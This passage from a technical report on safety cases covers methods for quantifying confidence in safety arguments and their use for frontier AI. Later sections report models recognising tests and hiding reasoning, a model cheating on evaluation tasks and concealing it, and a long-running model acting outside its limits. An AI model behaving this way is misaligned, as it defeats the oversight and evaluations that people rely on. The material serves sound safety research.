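Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a larger network to study how tests and a proof support the claim that software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The proof, which they call verification, relies on a specification that may be wrong. The checker that judges the test results may also be wrong, and this is more likely if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assumed that software always passes verification against a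 wrong specification and that a wrong checker never reports a failure.

In one example, each of the two lines alone leaves a doubt of 12%. Together they leave 4.5%, more than the 1.4% that multiplying the doubts would suggest. In another example, adding verification to the tests reduces doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

A third example isolates the effect of a shared flaw. The expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. If the checker would still be right in that case, the doubt after a successful verification and 4,602 tests without a failure is about 0.02%. If the checker would also be wrong, the doubt on the same evidence is 9.8%, more than 400 times as high.

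### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found beliefs under which a successful verification makes an expert less confident than the tests alone did.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 clean tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

This expert is almost certain that the specification is right, but expects software to pass verification only about 1% of the time if the specification is right and always if it is wrong. A pass therefore raises the expert's doubt about the specification from 0.04%, its level after the tests, to 3.7%. The expert also believes that if the specification is wrong, the checker almost certainly is too, in which case the clean tests provide no useful evidence.

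Tests can have the same effect without any verification. Under another set of beliefs, 17,921 clean tests reduce confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%, because so long a clean run suggests that the checker is missing failures. But Littlewood and Wright prove that, in their model, clean tests never reduce confidence in the claim that the software never fails.

They concede that some of these beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold them. Their cautious assumption about wrong specifications also strengthens the effect. But the examples show that an assessor should ask how likely a favourable result would be if the check itself were faulty. Engineers can often find out. In the three-node network, for example, they could feed the checker deliberately wrong outputs. If this convinced them that the checker worked, their confidence in the software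 would rise from 97% to 99.75%.

Littlewood and Wright found these effects by working through the algebra, using twelve numbers to describe the expert's beliefs. They warn that someone who just entered one set of numbers into a software tool would get a single answer and might trust it too much.

### Dempster-Shafer belief functions

In ordinary probability, an engineer who is 80% confident in a claim must assign a 20% chance to it being false, even without any evidence against it. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the engineer leave part of that 20% uncommitted. For each piece of evidence, the engineer divides a total of 1 among "true", "false" and "unknown". Belief in the claim is the share given to "true". Plausibility is the "true" and "unknown" shares added together, which is the highest that belief could rise if everything unknown turned out to support the claim.

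Suppose tests and an expert review both bear on a claim about a pump.

| | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Review | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Combined | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Dempster's rule, the original method of combination, multiplies each number in the first row by each number in the second. A product counts towards "true" if both sources favour "true", or if one does and the other is unknown:

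0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

In the same way, "false" gets 0.02 and "unknown" gets 0.06. The remaining 0.08 comes from multiplying the tests' value for "true" by the review's value for "false". The rule discards this contradictory result and divides the others by 0.92 so that they add up to 1. Belief in the claim is then 91%, and its plausibility is 98%.

The engineers then use these figures to calculate confidence in the next higher claim. Suppose that claim also depends on a backup generator starting, for which belief is 90% and plausibility is 100%. If the two requirements are independent, multiplying the two beliefs and the two plausibilities gives the higher claim a belief of 82% and a plausibility of 98%.

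Discarding contradictions can produce absurd results. Suppose one inspector is 99% sure that a leak is in a valve, another is 99% sure that it is in a pipe, and each gives the pump the remaining 1%. The pump is the only suspect they share, so Dempster's rule assigns it a probability of 100%. Researchers have proposed many other rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled how to combine such evidence. Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are independent, so it does not remove the problem of shared flaws.

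### Testing the published methods

The usual plan, as Nešić et al. (2021) describe it, is to accept a claim if the calculated belief exceeds a preset threshold. This works only if the calculation responds sensibly to bad evidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report by Graydon and Holloway (2016), examined twelve published methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. The journal *Safety Science* published a version of the study in 2017.

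Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples from each method's inventors where they could, then changed them slightly and looked for implausible results. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. Of the remaining three, they had no worked example to reproduce for two, and the example for the other was not suited to the test.

In one counterexample to a Dempster-Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues, the top claim is that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced all 21 hazards of a system. For 20 of the hazards, the evidence is a formal verification that the analyst rates 0.8 sufficient, 0.1 insufficient and 0.1 uncertain. The method calculates a belief of 0.801 in the top claim.

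Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the verification for one hazard had gone badly, and changed its ratings to 0.05 sufficient and 0.9 insufficient. The example gives each hazard equal weight, so the top claim loses only a twenty-first of the fall:

0.801 − 0.75/21 ≈ 0.765.

Belief is far above the remaining uncertainty of 0.096, so the method still accepts the argument. But the claim is that the engineers have dealt with all the hazards. If there is strong evidence that they have not dealt with one, good evidence about the other 20 cannot make up for that.

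The result also depended on how the analyst listed the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of them into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the calculated belief fell to 0.079 and the method rejected the argument.

Other methods failed differently. Graydon and Holloway tested a Bayesian network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng. When they reduced confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Another method rates a hazard log partly on whether the checker was independent, whether attendance records exist and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Because it asks whether that information exists, not what it shows, a log could get a very high score even if the two engineers involved had a long and well-documented history of incompetence.

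Only two of the twelve methods had any empirical support. One was tested in an experiment with 31 master's students, whose ratings differed from the method's by about one step on a five-point scale. The students' own ratings differed by nearly as much when they rated the same argument twice. The researchers also used the students' answers to set the method's parameters, and did not report testing it on new data. The other method was supported by a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed after a presentation that it would make assessments more accurate.

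Graydon and Holloway accept that a method may fail in odd cases and still do better than unaided judgement, but they want its inventors to show that it does. They suggest checking whether different analysts get similar answers, whether different but acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The last check would be the most convincing but the hardest, since accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

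They also point out that few inventors of these methods explain how to use the result. If a method calculates 80% confidence in a system's safety, an assessor still needs to know whether 80% is enough. People may also trust an exact-looking figure more than a verbal judgement based on the same evidence.

### Soundness first, numbers second

Bloomfield and Rushby respond that engineers should calculate confidence only for arguments that have already passed the Assurance 2.0 checks for soundness and unresolved defeaters. The example with 21 hazards would fail those checks because of its one bad verification. In their 2026 revision, they keep this order and recommend the numbers mainly for comparing the cost of more evidence with the confidence it would add.

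They also choose the formula based on how the lower claims support the higher one. The table uses their example of three lower claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the lower claims support the higher one | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true; dependence unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | at least 55% |
| All must be true; independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 61% |
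| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Average of the three | 85% |
| Any one is enough; their doubts overlap completely | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Any one is enough; independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 99.7% |

The same three figures can therefore give an overall confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%. Choosing the wrong row causes a much larger error than misjudging a lower-level claim by a few percentage points.

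The average is particularly easy to misuse. It is correct if exactly one of several situations will arise and the engineers want to know whether the system will cope with it. But if a reactor must survive every hazard on a list over its lifetime, all the claims have to be true, so one of the first two rows applies. With 20 hazards and 95% confidence in the claim about each, the average is 95%, but the confidence that all 20 claims are true is 36% if they are independent.

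Graydon and Holloway's objection about arbitrary lists also applies to averages. The average of one claim at 95% and another at 50% is 72.5%. If an engineer divides the first into ten claims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because ten parts of a test programme would each provide less confidence than the whole. That is true of tests, but an engineer might be just as confident about each of ten versions of a hazard as about the whole hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the objection better by weighting the claims. If each of the ten claims gets a tenth of the original weight, the average stays at 72.5%, although somebody has to estimate the weights.

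Another part of the method can be too pessimistic. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result of each step by confidence in its side-claim. In their example, tests give 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic inspection of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined figure is 99.5%. With 90% confidence in the side-claim that they really are independent, this falls to 89.5%, less than the tests provided alone. But if the side-claim is false, the engineers still have the tests. Allowing for both possibilities gives

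0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 99%.

Checking soundness before calculating confidence answers Graydon and Holloway's most damaging examples, because those arguments contained a claim that no careful reviewer would accept. The check doesn't help when reviewers accept a false claim. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their formulas, like most, respond weakly to one doubtful claim among many. They support the method with worked examples rather than the kind of trial that Graydon and Holloway requested.

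### The chance that the argument is wrong

Allowing for both possibilities matters most when a calculated risk is extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the risk only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

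Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's authors refined their calculation and reduced the stated risk to one in a trillion, the reader's answer would still be one in 100,000.

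For moderate risks the correction hardly matters. If the calculated risk were one in 1,000, as for the Sizewell B software, the same assumptions would raise it only to 1.01 in 1,000. At the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic aircraft failures, the correction would make up most of the corrected risk.

Ord and colleagues use retraction rates to show that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. But a safety case may get more checking than an ordinary paper, and a flaw matters here only if it affects the conclusion.

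To estimate the chance of a flaw for a particular argument, Ord and colleagues divide it into theory, model and calculation. The argument is sound only if all three are adequate:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculation).

In the reactor simulation, for example, the theory of heat could be right while the model omitted the reaction between steam and the fuel's casing. Calculations can also go wrong, even when the stakes are high. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply errors in about 1 to 2% of drug doses, and the 1999 loss of a NASA spacecraft because one program used imperial units where another expected metric. They think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. A long calculation gives many chances for such a mistake.

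The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. A bridge is not likely to fall just because a proof of its safety is wrong. If the reader had other reasons to put the risk at one in a million, the total would be about two in a billion, close to the report's figure. If the reader had no other information, a worst-case estimate would treat the event as certain whenever the argument is flawed, and the total would be about one in 1,000. A long safe record can rule out the worst possibilities, as it does in conservative Bayesian inference, but there may be no useful record for an event so harmful that it must not happen even once.

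One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated risk is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher. The objection would hold if the stated risk were, say, 50%.

Critics suggested that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that nobody published a probability, but that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a figure of less than one in 10⁴⁰ at a conference. That figure may follow correctly from the theory. But it could be taken as the actual risk only if the chance of a flaw in the argument, multiplied by the risk given such a flaw, were no higher than one in 10⁴⁰, and no track record of human reasoning could support that.

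Adding a second independent argument would help far more than having the first support a smaller figure. Suppose two arguments each support the one-in-a-billion figure and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million. If the risk is one in a hundred when both are flawed, the total risk is about one in 90 million, compared with one in 100,000 for a single argument. Most of that gain disappears if both arguments rely on the same mistaken theory.

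## Testing, simulation and expert judgement applied to advanced AI

The software that protects a reactor does one job in a limited set of emergencies and may stay unchanged for years. A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, responds to whatever its users type, and its developer replaces it within months. Developers can still test such a model, simulate its use, run experiments with people who use it and consult experts, but the results support narrower claims.

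### Tests without an operational profile

The 3/p rule assumes that test inputs occur in the same proportions as real ones. Nobody knows those proportions for a new model, because people find uses for it they did not have for the last one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also choose many test prompts because they are difficult or likely to cause failures. These prompts are good for finding faults, but if a model fails on 5% of them, its failure rate in ordinary use could be almost anything, depending on how often people send similar prompts.

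Malicious users create a difficulty that reactor emergencies do not, because they search for a model's faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives dangerous help in response to one prompt in ten million and receives a million prompts a day. It will then fail about once every ten days. If somebody publishes the kind of prompt that works, thousands of people may get dangerous help from the same model the next day. A claim about misuse therefore has to specify how skilled the attackers are and how many attempts they get.

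Models also change often. Under Littlewood's cautious rule for repaired software, the count of clean tests would restart with each release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI studied four releases in the company's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. Rates of misbehaviour changed between releases, but for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it did from one model to the next. Changes in use may explain part of this, and OpenAI also adjusted the instructions it gave the models.

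A popular AI service can quickly collect 100,000 conversations. If a representative sample of that size contains no instance of some misbehaviour, the rate of that misbehaviour is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Developers can therefore measure common, minor misbehaviour accurately after release, but they cannot wait until then to learn about a catastrophic failure.

### Models that recognise a test

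Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 by showing transcripts to separate copies of the model and asking whether each came from real use or from a test. The copies correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Most of the tests were recognisable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

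A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for explicit statements that it was being tested. They found these statements in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, such as scheming against the model's developers, and in 0.018% of samples from real conversations.

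Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.01%. In real use, where it classifies 5% of conversations as tests, the rate will be 0.95%, or 95 times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct this underestimate.

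Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. When Williams and colleagues did this, GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use on all three measures. At worst, the model in the example would then recognise 14% of the tests, and the testers would measure a rate of 0.86%, close to the true rate.

Astra, a newer OpenAI model, could tell about half the time that it was being tested, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Testers measure this recognition in different ways, so the figure does not show that Astra is less aware of tests than GPT-5.2. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

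### When a model cheats

Another problem is that models can cheat on tests. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It uses these tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

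| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which understates a model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates the ability if the same trick would not work outside the test. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

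Suppose a developer's safety case claims that the model cannot complete projects that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours. The first row supports the claim, the second is inconclusive and the third contradicts it. An engineer using QMU could not calculate a meaningful margin from these figures.

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This is an expert judgement that relies partly on the developer's figures. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

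The model also concealed some of its misbehaviour, according to METR's own observations and incidents that OpenAI shared with it. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour, because it suggested that the company would notice worse tendencies too. METR might worry more if it saw much less misbehaviour in future models, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Littlewood and Wright found the same pattern in software testing, where a long run without detected failures can suggest that the checker is broken.

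### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but users may send it billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how a model would behave at a much larger scale. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they estimated the probability that each prompt would produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording one success or failure. A prompt that the model refused in the test may still have a small chance of producing dangerous instructions.

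The riskiest prompts matter most, and extreme value theory describes how the highest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues give each prompt a score of −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three forms that the theory allows, in which the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, then for large n

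−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k).

They estimate C and k by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line.

In an invented example, the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460 (an exponent of 2.7), and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60 (an exponent of 1.8). A test that tried each of 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour.

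Many small risks can also add up. The chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, this is 63%.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of prompts. In one group of tests, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any single prompt, out of up to 90,000, would lead a model to produce a particular harmful statement about a dangerous substance. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so a minority of very large errors raised its average. It underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.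 In a smaller and more realistic test, which counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the error was a factor of about 1.5.

The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. In these experiments an AI model wrote the prompts for both sets, so the assumption was guaranteed to hold. But real attackers change their prompts in response to the model's answers, and ordinary users find new applications. The line also depends on only ten values, which may come from the wrong part of the distribution. If the dangerous prompts are of a kind that makes up 1 in 50,000, a test of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including one, and otherwise the line is fitted to data that contains none of them. The experiments covered forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as were tested, whereas a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the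 line to a million times the number tested.

### An experiment with novices

A model can score well on questions about biology without helping anyone do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models helped 153 people with little or no laboratory experience do such work. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

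Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the language models may have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. This is reasonable evidence that the models did not triple the chance of success, but it doesn't support the claim that they gave no help, or even that they less than doubled it. The trial also supports the absolute claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 12% of such novices would complete the core tasks with these models in these conditions.

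The interval is wide because so few people in either group succeeded. If access to the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues also combined results from all five tasks, using a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further through the steps of most tasks. Their clearest advantage was on the task of growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group.

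A safety case could use these results only with a further argument that they apply to its own model and its likely attackers. Real attacks would be harder than the trial, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were easier than the real work. But the participants were novices with four hours of training in using language models, and a practised user might get more from the models. The models also dated from mid-2025, and developers released two new ones during the eight-week trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

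### Comparing predictions with deployment

Engineers validate a simulation of reactor fuel by comparing its predictions with laboratory measurements. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is to predict how often it will misbehave and then check after release. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then graded real conversations the same way after the new model's release.

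Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, a forecaster who repeated the previous model's rates could also achieve a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the one model whose predictions the researchers fixed before looking at the results, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the rates would not change. It beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, but for only 3 of the other 9.

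The simulation was most useful for predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. Among categories where the rate changed by at least half and a comparison was possible, it predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused problems in the past, were correct 54% of the time.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. Because the users' messages were real, any remaining difference came from the simulated environment, such as its tools' responses. This environment caused most of the large errors. Without the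 errors it caused, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Developers can fix faults like these, much as engineers correct a simulation after comparing it with experiments.

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as code editors, are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and networks that keep changing. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions drawn from about 120,000 that OpenAI staff had run. When another model compared a real session with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, the code and other records, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected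 from guessing.

In the comparison with deployment, the same grader judged both sets of conversations. If it misses a subtle deception before release, it will probably miss it afterwards too, and the prediction will look accurate. The test data also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Such a simulation also reveals little about very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The researchers suggest importance sampling, which means simulating risky conversations more often and correcting for that afterwards. As with the cars, this would work only if they knew roughly which situations were dangerous.

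OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. In limited internal use, a model designed to work alone for long periods kept trying when earlier models would have given up, and sometimes acted outside the limits set for it. In one case it published its work after being told to share it only within the company. Some sequences of actions were unacceptable although each step looked harmless. The tests were designed for models that worked on shorter tasks, so OpenAI was in effect extrapolating beyond the tested range, as the engineers did with the foam that hit Columbia.

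OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a few of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious breach over the next several weeks. The replay is good evidence that the safeguards work on failures like the known ones, but much weaker evidence about failures that the next model might introduce. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

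### Experts' forecasts and risk models

Where neither tests nor deployment data exist, developers rely on experts to predict what a model would enable people to do. The biology trial allowed a rare check on such predictions. Before the results were known, specialists and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% for the internet group and 5.2% for the language-model group.

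The first forecast implied about nine successes and there were five, a difference that could be due to chance. The second implied about 21, and there were four. If each participant had a 27% chance of success, four or fewer successes would occur about once in a million trials. But the forecasters also expected language models to make success 2.25 times as likely, and that ratio lies within the trial's interval. The forecasters therefore greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with a language model, but the trial doesn't settle whether they overestimated how much the model helped.

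Hong and colleagues made the same kind of mistake when they planned the trial, assuming success rates of 19% and 40%. Novices found growing cells much easier than the team had expected, and other steps much harder. Overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it, but one trial cannot show that experts usually overestimate it. Forecasts of AI progress offer a better opportunity to find out, because many concern test scores that will be known within months. Organisers could use these forecasts as calibration questions, although people who predict scores well may not predict harm well.

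Analysts also use expert estimates to model the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and can build these models much like a reactor risk study. They choose a type of attacker and target, divide the attack into stages, and ask experts how likely the attacker is to get through each stage without AI. They then show the experts an AI model's test results and ask for the probabilities again. Other estimates cover the number of attempts and the damage from a successful attack.

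In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt one attack a year, and each attack has three stages. Without AI, the experts put the chances of passing them at 50%, 20% and 10%, so 1% of attempts succeed and there is one successful attack a year. With AI, they raise the chances to 60%, 30% and 20%, and expect 150 groups to try. The result is

150 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 5.4 successful attacks a year.

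If a successful attack costs £10 million, the AI model adds £44 million of expected damage a year.

This calculation multiplies four uncertain numbers. Suppose each is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If all the experts share a mistaken belief about how much AI helps, the four errors may be in the same direction and the product may be wrong by a factor of 16. Analysts can check the estimates for attacks without AI against records of past attacks, at least where victims report them. The estimates for attacks with AI are harder to check, because somebody has to judge from scores in artificial tests how much AI would help a real criminal.

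Such a model is still useful for finding which estimate matters most. In the example, the last stage accounts for a doubling of the risk, more than any other factor. An experiment on how much AI helps with that stage would therefore be more useful than another general forecast.

### What the system is and where it operates

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) questions whether safety engineering can be applied to advanced AI at all. Long, a doctoral student who works among safety engineers at the University of York, explains that engineers begin by drawing a system boundary, which separates the system they must make safe from its surroundings. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the engineers become responsible for things they cannot control. They then specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which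 they claim that the system is safe, and usually consider only its intended use.

Long argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. He says these are the problems of agent foundations, a field that seeks a general theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

The boundary of a coding agent is hard to define. Its developer could draw it around the model alone, or include its tools, its stored notes, the other agents it delegates work to and the people who supervise it. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent may choose its own tools and sources while it runs, so the system in use can differ from the one that engineers tested. An agent that keeps notes also changes from week to week, even if nobody updates it. The operating domain is just as hard to define. A driverless taxi can be approved for certain streets,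 but a general-purpose assistant has no comparable list of permitted situations.

Safety engineers can reply that they do not need a theory of intelligence to make limited claims. Feakins and colleagues observe that, in some uses, frontier AI already fits a standard definition of a safety-critical system, because its failure could kill people or seriously damage property. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied three existing safety-engineering methods to a coding agent inside an AI company and identified hazardous scenarios that current AI safety frameworks do not address. The analysis stopped where public information ran out, which suggests that missing data is an obstacle as well as missing theory. The paper specifies what companies would have to disclose for the analysis to continue.

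Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a review of 240 testing practices. They find that AI agents weaken all eight assumptions that established tests depend on, such as that behaviour is repeatable and objectives stay the same. The practices do not support broad claims about a whole system's behaviour. With better methods, they could support narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission or obeys rules that software enforces at runtime. Richard and colleagues would also give each piece of evidence an expiry condition and make a named party responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

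This works well for an agent that handles one company's invoices with a fixed set of tools. It works less well for a model released to the public, because the developer controls neither the tools people connect to it nor the tasks they give it. A narrow claim also depends on the agent staying within its boundary. A taxi has no reason to look for a way out of its permitted streets, but OpenAI's long-running model acted outside its limits while pursuing its assigned task. The safety case for a capable agent therefore has to include "the system stays within its operating domain" as a claim with its own evidence, rather than as an assumption.

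## Safety cases written for AI models

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe:

- An inability argument claims that the system could not cause one even if nobody restricted it.
- A control argument relies on monitoring or containment to stop a system that might otherwise be able to cause one.
- A trustworthiness argument claims that the system could cause one but consistently behaves as its developers intend.
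- A deference argument relies on the verdict of an AI adviser that is at least as credible as human decision-makers.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" (Clymer et al., 2024) treats a system as safe enough if the chance that it causes a catastrophe during a stated period is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. It describes four types of argument that a system meets this standard: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the system can be trusted not to cause one even though it could, or credible AI advisors judge it to be safe. The paper predicts that developers will move down this list as models become more capable. It also grades sixteen example arguments on practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none gets full marks on all three.

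Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched an early safety case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* for a model that many people use in open-ended ways. The case lists "red lines", capabilities that would make serious harm possible, and gives evidence that the model has not crossed them. They offered it as an illustration and did not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

### An argument that a model cannot help hackers

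*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. It is written for a hypothetical model, so it shows what a developer would have to prove but contains no test results. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit for "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test results to one.

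The template divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with a budget of $1,000 and several weeks to spare, wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure like a power or water system. The AI model gives "uplift" if it lets the non-expert perform as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Developers have to test at least the easiest ways of causing unacceptable harm. The reasoning is that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

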